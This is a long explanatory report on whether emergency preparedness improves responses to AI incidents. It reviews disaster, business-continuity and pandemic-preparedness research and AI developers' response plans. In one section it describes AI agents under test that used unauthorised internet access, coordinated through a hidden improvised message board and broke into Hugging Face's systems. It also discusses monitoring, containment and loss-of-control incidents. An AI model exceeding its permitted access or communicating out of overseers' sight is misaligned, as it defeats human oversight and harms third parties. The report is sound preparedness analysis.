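# Does emergency preparedness planning improve the response to AI incidents?

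## What is emergency preparedness, and how would we know it worked?

Emergency preparedness is the work that governments, hospitals, companies and other organisations do before an emergency to limit the harm it causes. It includes writing and rehearsing plans, agreeing who is in charge, and keeping people and equipment ready. Developers of advanced AI systems now do some of this work too, since their models can fail, help people do harm, or act in ways nobody intended. Practitioners have long disagreed about how much of the benefit comes from the plan itself.

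The best-known statement about planning comes from Dwight Eisenhower, who as US president told the National Defense Executive Reserve Conference on 14 November 1957 that "plans are worthless, but planning is everything". He said he had heard this "long ago in the Army", in the wording given by the Eisenhower Library. *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning Is Everything* (2020), a blog post that reprints research by the website Quote Investigator, reports that he credited a version of the saying to "a very successful soldier" in a 1950 letter. The popular variant with "useless" and "indispensable" comes from Richard Nixon's 1962 book *Six Crises*, according to the quotation archive WIST (2010).

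Eisenhower also gave a reason, which Shtar quotes in *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning is Everything*. An emergency is by definition unexpected, so it will not happen the way anyone planned for it. He said the first thing to do is throw out the plans and start again, but people who have not been planning cannot start to work intelligently.

That is two claims, and someone could accept one without the other. Planning may teach people a great deal and also produce a useful document. A page with the right phone numbers and the name of the person who may shut a system down helps an engineer at three in the morning who missed every meeting. A committee can also meet for a year without its members learning anything. Eisenhower's reasoning works best for emergencies that look nothing like the plan, but some emergencies closely resemble the previous one.

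### The parts of preparedness

It helps to separate five things that the word "preparedness" runs together.

A written plan sets out in advance who does what. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a set of slides from the technology investor In-Q-Tel, recommends that every AI system have a "Short-Term Containment Plan" before release. This plan covers what to do with the system while engineers find out why it went wrong, which can take weeks.

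The planning process is the meetings, analysis and negotiation that produce and revise the document. OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan in July 2026, when models it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company is now revising the plan by working out which model behaviours require escalation, which teams must join the response, and who may approve a restart. To settle these questions, security staff and alignment researchers have to learn how the other group thinks, which is roughly the benefit Eisenhower had in mind.

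*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) divides exercises, or rehearsals, into two groups. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through what they would do in an invented scenario, usually without time pressure. In an operation-based exercise, staff carry out their emergency tasks, normally in real time and with the proper equipment. In-Q-Tel runs a 60-minute tabletop exercise in which a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detector while officials are relying on it to judge a politically explosive video. RAND, a research institute, has participants act as the US president's most senior security advisers in an AI crisis. In an operation-based exercise at an AI developer, staff would actually halt a test run or withdraw a model, so only this kind of exercise can reveal that the mechanism for doing so does not work.

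Relationships mean that people who will have to work together already know and trust one another. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, have agreed to share safety information, which gives their staff a reason to get to know one another before an emergency. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) suggests another example: outside experts whom a company has vetted beforehand and can call in to advise or help patch a model.

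Pre-positioned capacity means people, equipment, software or authority that is ready for use before an emergency begins. Hugging Face learned its value while investigating the July break-in. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recounts that it detected and analysed the break-in largely with its own AI. Safety guardrails on commercial models hindered staff when they tried to analyse the attacker's commands, so they switched to an openly downloadable model on their own computers. SC Media quotes the company's advice to have such a model "vetted and ready before an incident".

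Capacity also includes decision rights, meaning settled authority to take an emergency step without further approval. At OpenAI, staff who receive the most severe alerts can now end the experiment concerned. The company expects the teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

These parts overlap in practice. Decision rights usually appear in a written plan, and people who rehearse together get to know one another. But a company can buy a plan from a consultant and have none of the other parts, or have a small experienced team and no written plan. So a finding that "prepared" organisations did better doesn't show which part helped them.

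### Incidents, responses and reports

Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must occur. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), requires actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, people's rights, property, communities or the environment. It classes events that could plausibly lead to such harm, including near misses, as "AI hazards". Brennen's definition includes potential harm. The wider definition is more useful for studying preparedness, because responders have to act before they know whether harm will follow. In this report, an AI incident is therefore an event in which an AI system's behaviour, failure or misuse causes harm or comes close to causing it. Under this definition, a developer that stops a dangerous test in time has responded successfully to an incident.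 The narrower definition would not count the test as an incident, so that success would be missing from the evidence.

Incident response is the work of detecting, containing, repairing and recovering from an incident. Containment means stopping the incident from spreading or continuing before anyone fully knows its cause. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) applies this idea to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control. Such a system may survive containment, but it must lose the capacity to operate freely, and it could regain that capacity if responders lift the containment before removing the threat.

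Rollback means replacing a deployed model or configuration with an earlier version. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage from NVIDIA's safety framework that lists rollback alongside withdrawing a model completely. Unlike withdrawal, rollback keeps the service running, but it only helps if the earlier version lacks the fault. It also cannot undo what the newer version has already done.

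Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes incident response from two activities that people often confuse with it. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a public authority, usually required by law once an event crosses some threshold. Information sharing is a continuing exchange between organisations, for instance about newly discovered ways to defeat a model's safeguards, and can happen without an incident. Incident response happens in real time, and the affected developer mostly leads it.

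California, New York and the European Union now require AI incident reports, but The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, points out that "reporting is not response". The Frontier Model Forum agrees that a duty to report does not create the ability to act. Its members are the companies that would have to report, so they have an interest in keeping that duty narrow, but they are right on this point, because a regulator can receive a perfect report about an incident that nobody has contained. The Forum also asserts that organisations with response playbooks, tested escalation procedures and existing outside contacts respond better than those that improvise. That claim is the one that needs testing, and the Forum gives no evidence for it.

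### Where the time goes

A response takes time, and the time divides into five stages. Someone or something detects a signal. Someone recognises what the signal means. A person with authority decides what to do, staff act on the decision, and then somebody verifies that the action worked. (Gruetzemacher uses "verification" for confirming that a suspected incident is real, which here is part of recognising.)

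Detecting a suspicious event and recognising it as an incident are separate steps. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the US government's standard guidance, cautions that it often takes further analysis to tell whether a suspicious event is an incident. OpenAI detected suspicious activity weeks before a related security incident but did not recognise what it meant. In late May 2026, one of its teams noticed that an AI agent under test was using an improvised message board, and that there had been internet access that the test's rules did not allow. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using such a board. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the on-call staff judged that the test did not need to stop. When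 the security incident followed on 5 July, the leaders handling it did not know that the message board existed, OpenAI says.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect such a gap can have. Suppose an AI agent is breaking into customer accounts, and the developer takes 4 hours to detect a signal, 24 to recognise it, 4 to decide and 8 to act, so the break-ins stop after 40 hours. Better tools that halve the time to act would save 4 hours, while better judgement that halves the time to recognise the signal would save 12.

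If harm grows steadily at 25 accounts an hour, the total after 40 hours without any improvement is 1,000 accounts. If it instead starts from a single account and doubles every 4 hours, the total over the same period is 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

| Invented case | Hours until harm stops | Accounts lost, steady growth | Accounts lost, doubling every 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 40 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
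| Half the time to act | 36 | 900 | 512 |
| Half the time to recognise | 28 | 700 | 128 |

With steady growth, the harm avoided is the rate multiplied by the hours saved, so faster recognition avoids three times as much harm as faster action (300 accounts against 100). With doubling, saving *s* hours avoids a share of the harm equal to 1 − 2^(−*s*/*D*), where *D* is the doubling time. Faster action then avoids half the harm (512 accounts), and faster recognition avoids seven eighths (896 accounts). Both avoid far more harm than they do with steady growth, but faster recognition avoids only 1.75 times as much as faster action, because the first few hours saved come off the end of the incident, when harm grows fastest.

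Shortening recognition reduces harm the most here only because it was the longest stage. An hour saved at any stage before the harm stops prevents the same amount of harm, so a developer that spots trouble at once but needs two days to withdraw a model would gain more from faster withdrawal. Real harm also can't keep doubling forever, because the agent eventually runs out of accounts. Time spent verifying adds no harm in the example if the action worked, but if it failed and nobody checked, the break-ins would continue.

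Preparation can also shorten a stage by changing what staff have to establish. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff pause the activity unless they can show that the alert is false, so they don't first have to prove that it is serious. In the example, a rule like that would cut the time spent recognising and deciding from 28 hours to half an hour. In the doubling case, the loss would fall from 1,024 accounts to about 9. The drawback is that every false alarm which staff cannot quickly dismiss interrupts somebody's work. Gruetzemacher's "circuit-breakers", automatic interventions modelled on the halts that stop trading on a falling stock market, remove the human decision altogether. Both approaches require somebody to choose the trigger beforehand. For loss of control, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*,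 found no clear thresholds for when an emergency response should begin.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

Suppose a developer with an excellent plan contains an incident in an hour. To tell whether the plan helped, we would need to know how long the same people would have taken without it, which nobody can observe. Researchers can only look for fair comparisons, which are rare in emergencies.

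One reason is that serious emergencies are rare and come without warning. Skryabina and colleagues attribute much of the lack of evidence on hospital exercises to this. An organisation may face one major emergency in a decade, and by then its staff, equipment and plan have all changed.

Comparing organisations can also mislead, because managers who pay for planning tend to hire good people and keep their backups in order too. Their organisations would probably cope better in an emergency even if nobody used the plan, so a correlation between planning and performance is weak evidence that planning helped. Comparisons can also make planning look useless or even harmful, because the places that expect floods and plan for them also get the worst ones.

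Hindsight distorts how we judge single cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* quotes OpenAI as conceding that, looking back, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But we can't judge whether the on-call staff made a mistake on 27 June without knowing how many similar alerts had been false alarms. OpenAI also estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be right, but the company expanded the system after it knew what the incident looked like. The events of 27 June also showed that an alert does not stop an incident by itself.

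Studies of preparedness often rely mainly on participants' perceptions, because asking people whether they felt prepared is easier than measuring lives saved or systems protected. Participants' confidence might go with competence, but it might also come from having enjoyed the exercise.

A scale from research on training, the Kirkpatrick model, helps to sort such evidence. It has four levels, which Skryabina and colleagues adapt to emergency exercises:

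1. Reaction: whether participants were satisfied. Staff at an AI developer might rate a tabletop exercise as useful.
2. Learning: what knowledge or skill they gained. They might now be able to name the person who can halt a test run.
3. Behaviour: whether they act differently afterwards. In a real incident, they might pause the run within the time limit, when previously they would have let it continue.
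4. Results: what difference this makes to the outcome, such as fewer stolen passwords or a shorter outage.

Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. Staff can enjoy an exercise but learn nothing, learn the procedure but freeze during an incident, or follow the procedure perfectly and still get a bad result because it was the wrong one.

The scale grades studies by what they measured, not by whether they can show cause and effect. A randomised trial that records only satisfaction gives good evidence about level one. A surgeon's belief that a rehearsal saved lives concerns level four, but it rests on the surgeon's guess about what would have happened without the rehearsal. Skryabina and colleagues collected beliefs of this kind after the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing.

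For AI developers, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for empirical testing and for playbooks proven in operation. Some of that testing could be done before a disaster. A developer could choose half of its on-call teams at random, train them, and then run an unannounced drill for all the teams, timing each stage from the first signal to the final check. This would measure behaviour in a drill rather than results in a real emergency, but choosing teams at random would reduce the bias that arises because better teams tend to prepare more.

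## Do firms and countries that score well on preparedness fare better?

The largest studies of preparedness compare hundreds of businesses, or most of the world's countries, after the same disaster. They measure real outcomes such as lost production or deaths, which are the top level of the Kirkpatrick scale. The strength of their evidence depends on how well the researchers accounted for other differences between the prepared and unprepared businesses or countries.

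### Businesses after a disaster

*Predicting Long-Term Business Recovery from Disaster* (Webb, Tierney and Dahlhamer, 1999) studied businesses in Santa Cruz County, California, which the Loma Prieta earthquake struck in 1989, and in southern Dade County, Florida, which Hurricane Andrew struck in 1992. Years after the disasters, a business's industry, finances and market reach predicted how well it had recovered, but its level of preparedness did not. Businesses that had closed could not answer the survey, so the study would have missed any effect of preparedness on whether businesses survived.

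A 1997 flood forced the evacuation of Grand Forks, North Dakota, and did $1 billion of damage. In *The impact of disasters on small business disaster planning*, Flynn (2007) found only marginal evidence that businesses that went through the flood planned more afterwards. The share of these businesses with a disaster recovery plan rose from about 5% to about 11%, according to *Make a recovery plan....or not* (2007), a blog post from The Resilience Institute, a university research centre. Among businesses that opened after the flood, 24% had a plan.

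Flynn measured how many businesses made plans, not whether the plans worked. But his figures do show that comparing planners with non-planners in Grand Forks could mislead, because it would partly mean comparing new businesses with old ones. The Resilience Institute also wonders whether the survivors, nearly all of whom had got through the flood without a plan, had decided that plans weren't much use. They may just as well have run out of money, or expected federal aid to rescue them again.

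*Pre-disaster planning and post-disaster aid* (Cole, Elliott and colleagues, 2017) uses richer survey data on 1,283 manufacturing plants in the six Japanese prefectures hit hardest by the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. Only 8.6% had a business continuity plan, which sets out how an organisation will keep running or restart after a disruption. Fewer had made specific practical arrangements: 5.1% had deliberately spread their purchases across several suppliers, 3.2% had arranged for other plants to take over production, and 2.2% had lined up alternative transport.

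The average plant stopped work for 16 days. After allowing for damage, industry, earlier sales and some other differences, Cole and colleagues estimated that plants with a continuity plan stopped for 13% fewer days, or about two days for an average plant. The difference was not statistically significant, and the standard error implies a range from roughly 28% fewer days to 6% more.

The plan's effect was significant only in a model that let the effect of each preparation vary with the damage. In that model, undamaged plants with a continuity plan stopped for 36% fewer days than undamaged plants without one, perhaps because they could replace missing supplies sooner. Each step up a scale of tsunami damage from 0 to 3 multiplied the ratio of days stopped with a plan to days stopped without one by a further 0.71. A plant with the worst tsunami damage and no earthquake damage would therefore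 stop for about 77% fewer days with a plan than without one (0.64 × 0.71³ ≈ 0.23).

This result rests on very few plants. Only 74 plants in the sample had tsunami damage, and about six of those had a plan if plans were spread evenly. The model also contains twelve planning terms, and we would expect about one of them to pass the loosest test of significance by chance. Four did, so chance probably doesn't explain all of them. But one of the four links planning to longer closures. Earthquake-damaged plants that had arranged for others to take over production stayed shut for longer, possibly because reopening was less urgent. *The Effectiveness of Pre-Disaster Planning and Post-Disaster Aid*, an earlier working paper by the same researchers, reported that planning had no significant effect on the number of days lost.

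They also compared sales in the six months from April 2011 with sales in the same months of 2010. Continuity plans made almost no difference overall. Practical arrangements looked better. Each step up in tsunami damage cut sales by about 35% at plants without diversified suppliers and about 9% at plants with them. But by the same arithmetic, perhaps four tsunami-damaged plants had diversified, so this is weak evidence that spare suppliers matter more than a written plan.

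Good management remains the main confound, although Cole and colleagues write that they can't think of an obvious hidden factor behind both planning and sales. Plants with overseas affiliates stopped for about 35% fewer days, which is roughly as large an effect as the best estimate for a continuity plan, even though firms don't open foreign factories to prepare for disasters. The survey had a question about affiliates, so the researchers could adjust for them, but it had none that would have let them adjust for how careful managers were.

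### The ranking that seemed to point the wrong way

Most of the argument about countries concerns the Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, and its partners published in October 2019, around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The index scores 195 countries from 0 to 100, and the United States scored highest. The scores are based on public information about prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which includes political stability, inequality and government effectiveness.

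In the first results, countries with better preparedness scores tended to report somewhat more COVID-19 deaths. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared countries' scores on both measures with reported deaths per million people up to July 2020. If preparedness had saved lives, the correlation should have been negative. It was +0.31 for the Global Health Security Index, on a scale where +1 means that two things rise together perfectly, and +0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation, the World Health Organization's voluntary assessment of a country's ability to handle outbreaks. Most published tests concluded that the index had failed, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*.

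Timing explains part of this. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked only at the major European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with better scores tended to have more deaths per head (a correlation of +0.52). The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so countries with better scores now tended to have fewer deaths per head. But the sample is small, and by 2021 access to vaccines might have mattered more than anything these countries had prepared in 2019.

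### What the corrections do

Two other problems make badly prepared countries look as though they did well in worldwide comparisons. Countries with weak health systems miss many of their COVID-19 deaths because they test less and keep poorer records. They also tend to have younger populations, and COVID-19 kills mainly older people.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index*, dealt with the first problem by using excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. They dealt with the second by dividing each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died at the rate seen in the United States:

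ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ (US COVID-19 death rate at each age × number of people of that age)

An example with invented numbers shows why this can reverse a ranking. Suppose 5% of people in a badly prepared country are over 65, and its officials record one in five deaths. In a well-prepared country, 20% are over 65, and officials record nine in ten deaths. In the reference country, 10 of every 1,000 people over 65 die, as do 0.5 of every 1,000 younger people.

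| Invented figures, per 1,000 people | Badly prepared, younger | Well prepared, older |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 0.39 | 2.16 |
| Excess deaths | 1.95 | 2.40 |
| Deaths expected from age alone | 0.975 | 2.40 |
| Ratio of excess to expected deaths | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The well-prepared country looks more than five times worse if we count only reported deaths. Including unreported deaths removes most of that gap, and also adjusting for age makes the well-prepared country look better.

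The real data showed a similar pattern. Across 183 countries, the correlation between index scores and excess deaths per head in 2020 and 2021 was +0.11, too weak to distinguish from zero. After the age correction, it was −0.39. Because richer countries also score better, Ledesma and colleagues then adjusted for income. Before this adjustment, each extra five points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.29 lower, against a world average of 1.79. Afterwards the difference was 0.21, so income accounted for just over a quarter of the apparent benefit.

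*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, a later paper also led by Ledesma, applies the corrections one at a time, holding income constant throughout. By day 300 of each country's epidemic, each extra 10% on the index was associated with 3% more reported deaths. This became 7% fewer deaths after correcting for missing deaths, and 10% fewer after also correcting for age. Only the last figure reaches even borderline statistical significance.

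The early papers therefore don't show that preparedness was useless or harmful. But the corrected result isn't robust either. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates of excess deaths from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle. When they used estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist* instead, the relationship disappeared.

The estimates differ mainly for poorer countries that lack good death records. For countries scoring below 40 on the index, the institute's estimates are generally two to three times the World Health Organization's. Ledesma and colleagues defend the institute's higher estimates because the other two sets seem to rely more on officially reported deaths, and because a study of bodies in Zambia found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the authorities had reported. That argument is reasonable, but where records are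 missing, the institute predicts deaths from other facts about a country. If those facts are correlated with low index scores, the model itself could produce part of the relationship that the researchers find. Several of Ledesma's team also work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, so other researchers should check their favourable verdict on its index.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records, which avoided most of the guesswork. They compared each country's deaths with its own pre-pandemic trend. This partly accounts for age, since a country with an older population already has more deaths in its baseline. In 2020 and 2021, countries with higher preparedness scores had lower excess mortality.

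When the researchers split the countries into advanced and emerging economies, the relationship weakened within each group and was no longer significant in most years. Advanced economies had both higher scores (58 on average, against 47) and fewer excess deaths, so the pooled result largely reflected the gap between the two groups. Preparedness may still have made a difference among similar countries, since splitting a sample of 59 makes a real effect harder to detect, but the most reliable death records provide little evidence that it did.

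### Trust as a rival explanation

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, studied 177 countries up to September 2021 and found no meaningful relationship between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. This was true of the Global Health Security Index, the Joint External Evaluation and the components of each. They corrected for missing deaths and adjusted infection rates for factors including season, altitude, population density and income. They adjusted death rates among the infected for factors including age, body weight and smoking. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic scored badly on preparedness but kept both rates low.

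This difference is awkward for Ledesma and colleagues because both teams used death estimates from the same institute. One possible reason for it is that preparedness modestly reduced infections and improved treatment, with each benefit too small to detect separately but the combined benefit detectable in total deaths. Another is that Bollyky and colleagues adjusted for more variables. Neither team's approach is obviously wrong, but a large effect of preparedness should have appeared in both analyses.

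Countries with higher trust did have fewer infections. Bollyky and colleagues estimated that, if the relationship is causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government would have reduced infections worldwide by 12.9%, and doing the same for trust in other people would have reduced them by 40.3%. Denmark's level of trust is higher than in about three quarters of the countries measured. The proposed mechanism is that people who trust the authorities follow their advice, and people who trust their neighbours expect them to follow it too. Consistent with this, countries with higher trust had higher vaccination rates, at least among the richer countries where people could get vaccines. It also fits that trust had no relationship with the share of infected people who died, which depends more on age and medical care than on whether people stay at home.

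But the evidence for trust is correlational, like the evidence for preparedness, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss the index for that reason and still accept the 40% figure for trust. People trust one another less where incomes are unequal and officials are corrupt, and either of those could spread disease in other ways. The trust surveys ran from 2017 to 2021, so some people may have answered after seeing how their government handled the virus, and a good response could have raised their trust. Bollyky and colleagues say they did not design the study to find causes. After they adjusted for season, altitude, income and other factors, about 61% of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained.

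The two explanations also overlap. A government can earn trust before an emergency, for instance by working with local leaders people already listen to. That would be a form of preparation, though a checklist of laboratories and plans would mostly leave it out.

### How much is left for the plan?

A country's overall score reflects its hospitals, laboratories and politics as well as its emergency plan. Ledesma and colleagues also tested each part of the index separately, which is a closer test of whether the plan itself helped. The table shows the change in the death ratio associated with five extra points on each part, after adjusting for income. The ranges are wider than usual because the researchers corrected for running 57 tests.

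| Part of the index | Change in death ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.21 | −0.32 to −0.10 |
| Access to communications infrastructure | −0.17 | −0.30 to −0.04 |
| Exercising response plans | −0.11 | −0.29 to 0.06 |
| Public confidence in government | −0.08 | −0.14 to −0.02 |
| Emergency planning as a whole | −0.07 | −0.15 to 0.00 |
| Having a national public health emergency plan | −0.05 | −0.11 to 0.01 |

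The figure for having a national plan is about a quarter of the figure for an effective government, and it might be zero. The figure for exercises is larger but too uncertain to support much of a conclusion. Five points may represent very different amounts of real change in different rows, so the order of the figures matters less than their ranges. Still, the table doesn't seem to show that having a plan accounted for most of the difference in mortality. When the researchers used the other two sets of death estimates, only the risk environment, the category that contains government effectiveness, was still associated with lower mortality. Even that link is uncertain, because Bollyky and colleagues found no significant relationship between government effectiveness and either of their outcomes.

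The United States had the highest preparedness score of all, but 40 of the 57 high-income countries in the study had lower death ratios, even after the corrections. Ledesma and colleagues blame states acting independently, rules that delayed testing, and mixed messages to the public. Australia, New Zealand and Iceland had some of the lowest ratios, which the researchers credit to fast, well-coordinated responses.

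More statistical adjustment can't fully separate the effect of plans from that of general competence. Each row in the table comes from a separate calculation, so the row for national plans also includes some of the benefit of whatever else well-run governments do. Adding government effectiveness to the same calculation would remove that benefit, but if effective governments save lives partly by writing and following good plans, it would also remove some of the plans' own effect. A better test would follow the same countries or firms through several emergencies and check whether those that improved their plans did better the next time than similar ones that hadn't.

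These comparisons also group good plans with bad ones. Ledesma and colleagues describe the index as "an inventory of the resources and plans available", and a country can get credit for a plan that doesn't suit the disease it faces, as happened with the UK's plan for pandemic influenza. The Japanese survey asked whether a plant had a continuity plan, yes or no. But Cole and colleagues report that when the Development Bank of Japan questioned 28 companies after the earthquake, about as many had a plan they didn't use or hadn't trained staff for as had a plan backed by training. If half of all plans cut stoppages by a quarter and the other half did nothing, the average reduction would be about 13%. Cole and colleagues found a reduction of that size in their simplest comparison, but could not distinguish it from zero.

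## Why do written plans fail in real emergencies?

In the 1970s the Disaster Research Center, a group of US sociologists who have done fieldwork after disasters since 1963, compared emergency medical care in 29 disasters with many casualties. In most of them responders did not follow their plan to any great extent, according to Auf der Heide's *Disaster Response*, an emergency physician's guide to this research. They followed a pre-existing communications plan in only 21% of the disasters, and took casualties to hospital in the way the plan prescribed in fewer than half.

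Those figures don't show that the plans were bad or that responders were wrong to abandon them. When a disaster struck, one hospital administrator opened the plan and found that it sent all the victims to wards four floors up, reached by two slow, old elevators. The administrator dropped the plan at once, and was probably right to. In other places, the key people had never understood the plan or learned their part in it, so even a perfect plan would have gone unused.

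Some officials never meant to use their written plans. An emergency services coordinator in California showed researchers a three-inch volume on the shelf, which she called a "compliance plan" because the city had submitted it to the state. She then took a thin handbook out of her desk drawer and said it was the real plan. It had names, telephone numbers, places to find equipment, and a checklist for each type of disaster. The handbook was also a written plan, though people often use stories like this to argue against written plans.

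### Problems that the response creates

The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli, who helped to found the Disaster Research Center, distinguished two kinds of demand on responders in *Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing* (1994). Agent-generated demands come from the hazard itself, such as the need for sandbags in a flood or medical examinations after a radiation leak. Response-generated demands come from the effort to help. Somebody has to mobilise people, divide up the work, pass on information, make decisions and coordinate everyone who turns up.

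Many plans cover the hazard in detail and the response only briefly, even though planners can settle much more about the response in advance. The demands of the response recur in every disaster, while planners can prepare only up to a point for the demands of the hazard, which vary from one disaster to the next.

A plan can fail simply because so many organisations respond. Canadian researchers counted 346 organisations at the scene of a large fire near Nanticoke, Ontario, in 1990, and 68 fire departments arrived at another disaster that the Center studied. Only 44% of the communities in the 29-disaster study had a plan for emergency medical care that covered more than one organisation, and some of those plans covered just two or three. In January 1982, an airliner crashed into the Potomac River in Washington on the same day as a subway derailment. The city's fire department and transit authority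 had already held three drills together, but the suburban rescue units, the city police and the area's hospitals had not taken part in any of them.

Quarantelli also insists that a disaster differs in kind from a large accident. Fire crews are right to race to a burning house, but if they race to a fire involving an unknown chemical, they can turn a small accident into a disaster. Rushing every patient to the nearest emergency room works on an ordinary day but overloads that hospital when there are two hundred patients. He therefore ranks an appropriate response above a fast one, and even wants planners to slow down the helpers converging on a disaster. So saving an hour prevents harm only if responders then do the right thing.

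Auf der Heide also recommends using disaster procedures every day wherever possible. Ambulance crews in Sacramento County, California, did this by assigning every patient a triage category, a grade of urgency, so nobody had to learn the system in the middle of a disaster. This is compatible with the earlier advice, because crews can use a familiar procedure while changing what they put first. Without daily use, nobody would remember the procedures, but a planner who relied on daily use alone might treat a disaster like an ordinary busy shift.

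### Plans for people who don't exist

Many plans fail because they describe what people should do in an emergency instead of what people are likely to do. Auf der Heide (2006), in *The Importance of Evidence-Based Disaster Planning*, compares seven common assumptions about medical care with field research.

Together, the assumptions describe a response in which dispatchers send the right crews, who find the victims, sort and decontaminate them, warn the hospitals, and then send patients by ambulance, worst cases first, spread evenly among the area's hospitals. In practice, survivors do most of the early searching, and most casualties reach hospital by car, taxi, bus or police vehicle, or on foot. They go to the nearest or most familiar hospital, whose staff often learn of the disaster from the first patients or from the news. The least injured tend to arrive first, because the others are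 trapped or unconscious, and every bed may be full by the time the serious cases arrive.

Most of the remedies he proposes are cheap changes to the plan. Hospitals can hold some beds back and base the first hour on staff who are already in the building and have authority to activate or change the plan. They can prepare to wash contaminated patients with fire hoses and warm water, because nobody will have time to set up special equipment. This part of the research supports writing better plans, since a hospital manager could read it and rewrite the plan in a week.

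The belief that crowds panic has done more damage. In a survey of 354 residents of one Delaware county, 84% thought panic was a major problem in disasters, and later surveys found that many emergency workers agreed. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* (Auf der Heide, 2004) reports that the Disaster Research Center studied more than 500 events and found that panic had very little practical importance. Frightened people do run from danger, but that is usually sensible, and they rarely flee irrationally and without regard for others. Officials who expect panic may delay a warning or make it vague, and people ignore vague warnings.

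A 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky suggests that fear of causing panic can hinder an evacuation. Investigators found that guests had mostly left calmly and that staff had gone back in to help, although British newspapers blamed panic for the deaths. Nearly all the dead were in the Cabaret Room, where people were the last to hear about the fire. The comedians on stage carried on even after the announcement, and some people there seem to have worried more about causing panic than about getting the guests out. The room also held three times as many people as its exits could handle, so an earlier warning might not have saved everyone.

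Russell Dynes, another founder of the Center, traced such mistakes to a military model of emergencies, in which a disaster produces chaos that only command and control can end. *Community emergency planning* (Dynes, 1994) argued that the analogy is false and proposed that planners start from continuity, coordination and cooperation instead. People and organisations mostly go on behaving as they did the day before. A hospital, a power company and a city government each have their own chain of authority and all have to act at once, so a plan that puts a new commander above them describes an arrangement that won't happen. Quarantelli adds that armies don't really fight this way either.

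This criticism counts against inventing a hierarchy over independent organisations, but it doesn't show that one organisation should leave open who may shut down a dangerous machine. McEntire, Boudrot and colleagues, in *Planning and Improvisation in Emergency Management*, report that Dynes wanted the people who held authority before the emergency to keep it, which requires everybody to know who they are. Auf der Heide blames some of the confusion at hospitals on a lack of clear responsibility in the field for passing on information about casualties.

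The research also has limits. Most of it concerns moderate-sized peacetime disasters in the United States. Quarantelli explicitly excludes catastrophes, and accepts that command and control might be needed if the army were the only national institution still working. McEntire and colleagues say most studies of planning rely on interviews with individual emergency managers or on anecdotes.

Ronald Perry and Michael Lindell turned the findings into ten guidelines in a 2003 article in the journal *Disasters*. Governments were spending heavily on written terrorism plans after the September 11 attacks, and Perry and Lindell worried that the documents were distracting people from planning. They regard a written plan as a snapshot of the planning process. They told planners to start from accurate knowledge of the threat and of how people behave, to encourage appropriate action, and to leave room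 for flexibility. They also advised organisations to plan together, combine their plans for different hazards, train the people involved and test the arrangements. Finally, they told planners to expect resistance, keep revising, and remember that managing an emergency takes different skills from planning for one.

Government Technology's *Emergency Planning*, an extract from a 2007 textbook for local officials, gives a similar list and explains why the advice about appropriate action is hard to follow. Sometimes the best move is to mobilise staff and wait for more information, but an emergency manager does not want to be seen "doing nothing". All this advice is based on decades of field observation, but researchers have not tested it by having some towns follow the guidelines and others not.

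### Fantasy documents

Research can correct a planner's honest mistakes about how people behave. The sociologist Lee Clarke described a harder problem in *Mission Improbable* (1999). Every plan has a practical use in guiding action and a symbolic use in showing an audience that somebody has the danger under control. Clarke used the term "fantasy document" for a plan that has almost no practical use because it reassures its audience but could not work as written.

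Clarke's main examples were plans to clean up a huge oil spill in Alaska, to evacuate part of Long Island after an accident at the Shoreham nuclear power station, and to protect Americans in a nuclear war. Nobody had done any of these things on the scale required, so the planners had no experience to correct their assumptions. They relied on comparisons instead, treating an enormous spill like many small ones, or a nuclear attack like a natural disaster. Clarke did not think they were usually lying. Many believed in their plans, and the comparisons made the tasks look like things their organisations already knew how to do.

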